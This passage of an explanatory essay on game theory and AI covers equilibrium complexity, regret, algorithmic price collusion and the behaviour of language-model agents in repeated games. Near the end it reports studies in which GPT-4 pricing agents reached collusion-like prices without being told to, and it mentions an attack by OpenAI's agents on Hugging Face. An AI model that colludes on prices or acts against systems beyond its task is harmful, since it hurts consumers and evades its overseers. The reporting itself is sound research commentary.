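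For engineers who do want a local equilibrium, he and three co-authors published a method called STON'R ("Stay On the Ridge") in 2023. It starts at a corner of the permitted box and tries to satisfy the equilibrium conditions one coordinate at a time, following a curve on which the conditions already met still hold. Like the path through coloured triangles in the proof that equilibria exist, this path can't loop back on itself, so it must end at a local equilibrium. But it may be extremely long, and Daskalakis notes that the method's convergence is "necessarily not poly-time". STON'R also uses second derivatives, and a full table of these for a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. He suggests "cutting corners" to make a version that needs only slopes, but it would not automatically keep the guarantee.

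### The practical record

Daskalakis has sometimes made claims much stronger than his theorems, which cover only the worst case. In *Complete Publications*, the annotated list on his MIT website, he writes that training complex models by competing gradient descent "is just not going to work, even in two-agent settings".

GANs often did work, with effort. The Harvard slides illustrate cycling with pictures from a 2017 paper by Luke Metz and colleagues, in which a generator that should cover several clusters of data keeps jumping from one to another. When Metz and his colleagues trained the generator to account for several future updates of the discriminator, its output spread over the clusters. By 2019 GANs were producing faces that many people took for photographs. Engineers could judge the results by looking at the images, without showing that training had reached even a local equilibrium.

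Image generation has since largely moved to other methods, especially diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Daskalakis's papers on generative models from 2023 to 2025 are about diffusion. Training a diffusion model means minimising one loss with no opponent, so the shift fits his view that one learner is easier to train than two. But the shift is weak evidence for that view, because diffusion models had other advantages, such as capturing more of the variety in their training data.

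Games with hidden information are a better test because researchers can measure how far a player is from equilibrium, usually by its exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could win from it. Many researchers had assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in these games and had built special methods from game theory. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Max Rudolph and colleagues compared the two approaches over thousands of training runs in five large games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The special methods did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a network to make successful actions more likely.

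This counts against the idea that learning in games always needs specially designed algorithms. But the generic methods in the comparison also reward players for staying unpredictable, which can damp cycling. The researchers expected these methods to do well because of a game-theoretic analysis of such rewards. The structure of the games was also favourable. Although a player's utility is non-concave in the network's parameters, the underlying game is a finite two-player zero-sum game, which has a mixed equilibrium and a well-defined value. Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich had already shown in 2020 that this kind of structure can help, by proving that two players running policy gradient independently can reach equilibrium in zero-sum games that move between different states.

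Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, is the most impressive case. Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported in late 2025 that they had trained a program far stronger than the best human players for a few thousand dollars, after much more expensive projects had fallen short. They combined reinforcement learning through self-play with search during each game, and described both as general approaches. Bhatia and Rashtchian had cited AlphaGo and Libratus as evidence that success in games takes game-specific expertise, but the Stratego result suggests that less of it is needed than before.

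Stratego is also a two-player zero-sum game, and results for such games may not carry over to others. According to *Complete Publications*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that outside this class, equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current state are intractable to compute. This holds even for two players who know the game and expect it to last two rounds.

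## What can be predicted about learning algorithms and AI agents that interact?

Players who never reach a Nash equilibrium may still behave predictably on average. The usual way to show this is through regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over T rounds by playing the best single action throughout, if everyone else had moved exactly as they did:

Regᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ)

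Here aᵗ lists every player's action in round t, and a₋ᵢᵗ lists every action except player i's. Several simple learning rules keep regret growing more slowly than T whatever the opponents do, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. One of them, Hedge, updates the probability of each action after every round by multiplying it by a factor that is smaller the worse that action would have done, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

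Suppose all the players use such rules for T rounds, and we pick one of those rounds at random. The formula, divided by T, gives the most that player i could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. If that gain is below ε for every player, the distribution of the randomly picked round is by definition an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds even if play never settles and keeps cycling.

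This forecast is useful in a two-player zero-sum game, because the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games it can allow many different outcomes. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers meet at a junction. If both stop, each gets 6. If only one stops, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go, they crash and each gets 0.

| Forecast | Total payoff | Chance of a crash |
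|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium (one goes, one stops) | 9 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium (each stops two-thirds of the time) | about 9.3 | 1 in 9 |
| Equal-chance signal over the three safe outcomes | 10 | 0 |
| Any coarse correlated equilibrium | 7.2 to 10.5 | up to 1 in 5 |

The signal works like a traffic light that shows each driver only their own instruction. Both drivers do best to obey it. A driver who sees "stop" knows that the other is equally likely to see "stop" or "go", so stopping earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. A driver who sees "go" knows that the other will stop, so going earns 7 and stopping earns 6.

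In the worst case, the drivers crash in a fifth of the rounds. In the others, one goes and the other stops, with each driver going in half of them. Each earns 3.6 on average. Always stopping would also have earned 3.6, and always going only 2.8, so neither has any regret. Someone who knows only that both drivers have low regret can't rule out this result.

Low regret can be compatible with prices that look like a cartel's. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to a buyer who will pay up to $10. They set prices in whole dollars. The cheaper shop makes the sale, and they split it if they tie. Both charge $10, then $5, then $3, and repeat, so each earns 5 + 2.50 + 1.50 = $9 per cycle. The best fixed price against this cycle is $9, which wins only the $10 round and so also earns $9. Neither shop has any regret, but the average price is $6, compared with at most $2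 in a Nash equilibrium of the one-off game.

A stricter measure, swap regret, detects this. Under it, a player can revise each action separately, for example by charging $9 whenever they charged $10, $4 whenever they charged $5 and $2 whenever they charged $3. These changes would have earned a shop $15 per cycle. If every player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, such as the traffic light, in which no player gains by switching even after learning which action they are supposed to take.

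### Daskalakis's positive results

Daskalakis has spent much of the past decade studying how far such guarantees extend. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) analyzes Optimistic Hedge, which adjusts Hedge the way his optimistic method for GANs adjusts gradient descent. With ordinary Hedge, regret can grow like √T even in games with two players and two actions. If everyone uses Optimistic Hedge, each player's regret is at most proportional to m log n log⁴T, where m is the number of players and n is the number of actions each player has. Average play then approaches coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate close to 1/T, compared with the 1/√T that ordinary Hedge guarantees.

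The improvement is asymptotic. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring constants and the size of the game, log⁴T drops below √T only after about 13 trillion rounds. The algorithm may do far better than the bound, as earlier experiments had suggested. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) aims for regret that does not grow with T. For forecasting, the assumptions matter more than the rate. The bound assumes that every player runs the same algorithm, chooses from a finite list of actions, and sees after each round what every action would have earned, whereas a real shop sees only what it sold at the price it charged.

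Swap regret is harder to control, especially when a player has very many actions, as in poker or in choosing a neural network. With classical methods, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. In *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) removed this dependence. They start with any learner whose ordinary regret falls to ε after M rounds, and stack d copies that update at different speeds. The combined learner has swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after Mᵈ rounds. Approximate correlated equilibria therefore exist wherever no-regret learning is possible, including in some games with infinitely many actions.

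The number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of copies. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a learner needs 100 rounds to reach ordinary regret of 0.1, then ten copies guarantee swap regret of 0.2 after 100¹⁰ rounds. At a billion rounds a second, that takes about 3,000 years. Dagan and colleagues also proved that when there are very many actions, every method needs a number of rounds that is exponential in some power of 1/ε.

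Equilibria can be harder to compute when a game unfolds over time. In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the situation they face next, as when two firms' investments change their future costs. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed that coarse correlated equilibria, like Nash equilibria, are intractable to compute when behaviour can depend only on the current situation, even if the players take turns. When only one player acts at a time, there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, so relaxing Nash equilibrium to coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't make the computation easier.

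They avoided the problem by letting behaviour depend on the step number too. If the game has a last step, one can solve that step first and work backwards. When the players don't know the game and have to explore it, the algorithm they designed learns such an equilibrium in polynomial time. The amount of experience it needs grows only linearly with the number of players, whereas in earlier methods it grew exponentially. But the players must all run the algorithm and share a source of random numbers, which is more realistic for a team of robots trained by one engineer than for rival firms.

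When players choose neural networks, coarse correlated equilibria exist under mild conditions but are NP-hard to find. Cai and colleagues therefore limit the changes that a player considers. If each player has a finite list of possible changes, an efficient algorithm drives the average gain from any of them toward zero, even when utility is non-concave. With a list of 1,000 changes and 10,000 rounds, the average gain falls to roughly 0.03, ignoring constants. If a player considers all small moves of a certain kind up to a distance δ, ordinary gradient descent reduces the possible gain to about δ². For the full set of small moves, getting substantially below δ² is NP-hard, even with only one player. These results predict that players won't benefit from the changes they consider, but they are of little use in predicting what happens if a firm tries a different change.

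Recent work suggests that even correlated equilibrium is a poor forecast in large games. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies games that have a short description but an enormous number of strategies, such as choosing routes through a network. It proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of reasonable size in such games can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. One of the results, for moderate precision, depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof, but the paper treats the conjecture as open until human experts have verified it. If the proof holds, it will also complete the 2022 work on stochastic games, part of which relies on the same conjecture.

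Their result on learning doesn't depend on a conjecture. In games played as a sequence of moves, such as poker, any learner needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee very low swap regret, however much computing power it has. A forecaster therefore can't assume that independent learners will get close to a correlated equilibrium of such a game in a reasonable time, though some other method might still compute one quickly. Ordinary regret is easier to control, but keeping it low doesn't rule out pricing like the two shops'.

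### Pricing algorithms

In his talks, Daskalakis illustrates the danger with a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. They simulated two identical firms, each with a pricing program that could only set prices, observe its own profit and adjust. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each price, given both firms' previous prices. Profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

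These programs did settle in nearly every run, usually after hundreds of thousands of rounds, but they settled on high prices. When those prices held steady, each program would have earned more by undercutting the prices its rival actually charged, so its regret kept growing. Regret is calculated as if the rival's moves were fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that made undercutting unattractive. A forecast that assumed low regret would have failed to predict this outcome.

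Regret may be more useful to a regulator than to a forecaster. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 that regulators audit pricing programs by estimating a strict form of regret from the programs' records. A program that passes the audit can't have been missing easy gains from undercutting. Anagnostides and colleagues likewise cite swap regret as a safeguard against high prices, and note that collusion is still possible when only ordinary regret vanishes.

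Economists disagree about how much the simulations reveal about real markets. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argued that apparent collusion can result from programs exploring too little rather than from a sophisticated strategy. Better programs might then charge less. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel questioned whether firms would use algorithms that learn so slowly. But a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggests that pricing software can raise margins in real markets. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour, so the evidence is not conclusive.

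### Language-model agents

A language model can learn how to price without hundreds of thousands of rounds. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in a market like Calvano's, in runs of 300 rounds. Each agent saw its market history and its own notes from earlier rounds, and the instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices still ended up above the competitive level, and the agents' written plans often included avoiding price wars. Small changes to the instructions' wording changed prices considerably. This makes forecasting harder, because a rival or regulator may know which model a firm uses but not the prompt.

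Such agents seem to have low regret on some tasks but not on others. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, presented in 2025, Chanwoo Park, Xiangyu Liu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Kaiqing Zhang had models make repeated decisions and told them after each round how every option would have done. GPT-4's regret was often as low as that of standard no-regret algorithms, including in repeated games, but the researchers also found simple cases in which it did not vanish. The high prices in Fish's experiment imply substantial regret, for the same reason as with Calvano's programs.

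Players with high regret can still do well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two players who always cooperate therefore have high regret and good payoffs. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated game with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, varying how likely each match was to end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's tended to keep cooperating even when this lowered their payoffs. So two agents given the same rules and payoffs can play quite differently depending on who trained them, and an equilibrium calculation would not show this difference.

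Elif Akata and colleagues, also in 2025, reported that in ten-round games GPT-4 did well when it could look after its own interests but coordinated poorly. In one game, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, and people often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner who alternated, though it improved when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. Taking turns is a simple correlated equilibrium, so even simple ones don't necessarily emerge. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its particular failures are a poor guide to current models.

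Some regularities in how agents behave have little to do with equilibrium. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Knowing about that bias could help someone designing a real market of this kind more than knowing the equilibria.

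Daskalakis discussed AI agents in his September 2026 interview. A HuffPost Greece headline has him saying that the danger of losing control is real and not hypothetical, but TyposThes and Sofokleousin.gr quote him directly as saying the opposite. The direct quotation is better evidence of his view than the headline.

In the interview, Daskalakis also describes a kind of unpredictability that is separate from his argument about equilibria. He considers it inherent in how large neural networks are trained and operate, so it would affect even an agent acting alone. He doubts that anyone will ever have methods to certify the reliability of large language models. If he is right, the theorems about regret would be harder to use for forecasting, because they assume a known learning rule and nobody could certify that a language model follows one. He advises keeping agents that run code in strictly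 isolated environments, off the internet, and cites a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

By Ζαφειροπούλου's account, he also said that such agents can work together in groups. His remark there about their capacity for complex strategy is hard to reconcile with his 2023 caveat about standard training, but he has not said he changed his mind. The experiments partly support both statements. Payne and Alloui-Cros's models adapted to their opponents without training for the tournament, while GPT-4 had to be prompted to anticipate a partner who was simply alternating.

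In *Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory* (2024), Daskalakis and his colleagues modeled *Romeo and Juliet* with the help of language models. To do this, they had to give the characters choices and payoffs. An analyst studying agents that negotiate in ordinary language faces a similar problem, and must first work out the agents' options and what they want.

### Agents that can read each other

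Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a different reason to doubt standard forecasts. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), he and Caspar Oesterheld point out that developers can copy AI agents, run them in simulation and, in some cases, let others inspect their code. These possibilities can change which outcomes are stable, but standard game-theoretic models mostly leave them out.

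Suppose that each driver in Chicken hands control to a program that can read the other driver's program. Both submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, stop. Otherwise, go." Both drivers then stop, and their payoffs total 12, which is more than any correlated equilibrium of the original game can achieve. A driver who submits any other program faces an opponent that goes, and can get at most 2. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium.

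Inspection makes good outcomes possible but no easier to predict, because these games have too many equilibria. For example, both programs could stop only about a quarter of the time, and always go if the other program is different. Each driver would then average 2, and neither could do better by submitting another program. The drivers' total in equilibrium can therefore be anything from 4 to 12, compared with 7.2 to 10.5 for coarse correlated equilibria.

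Exact matching is also fragile, since one extra space in a program would make the other driver go. Researchers have designed programs that simulate their opponent instead of comparing text, but companies rarely let competitors inspect or run their agents in private. Many firms already build their agents on the same few models, so copies are common. In Fish's main experiments, both sellers were copies of GPT-4, so their high prices may partly reflect two copies reasoning alike.
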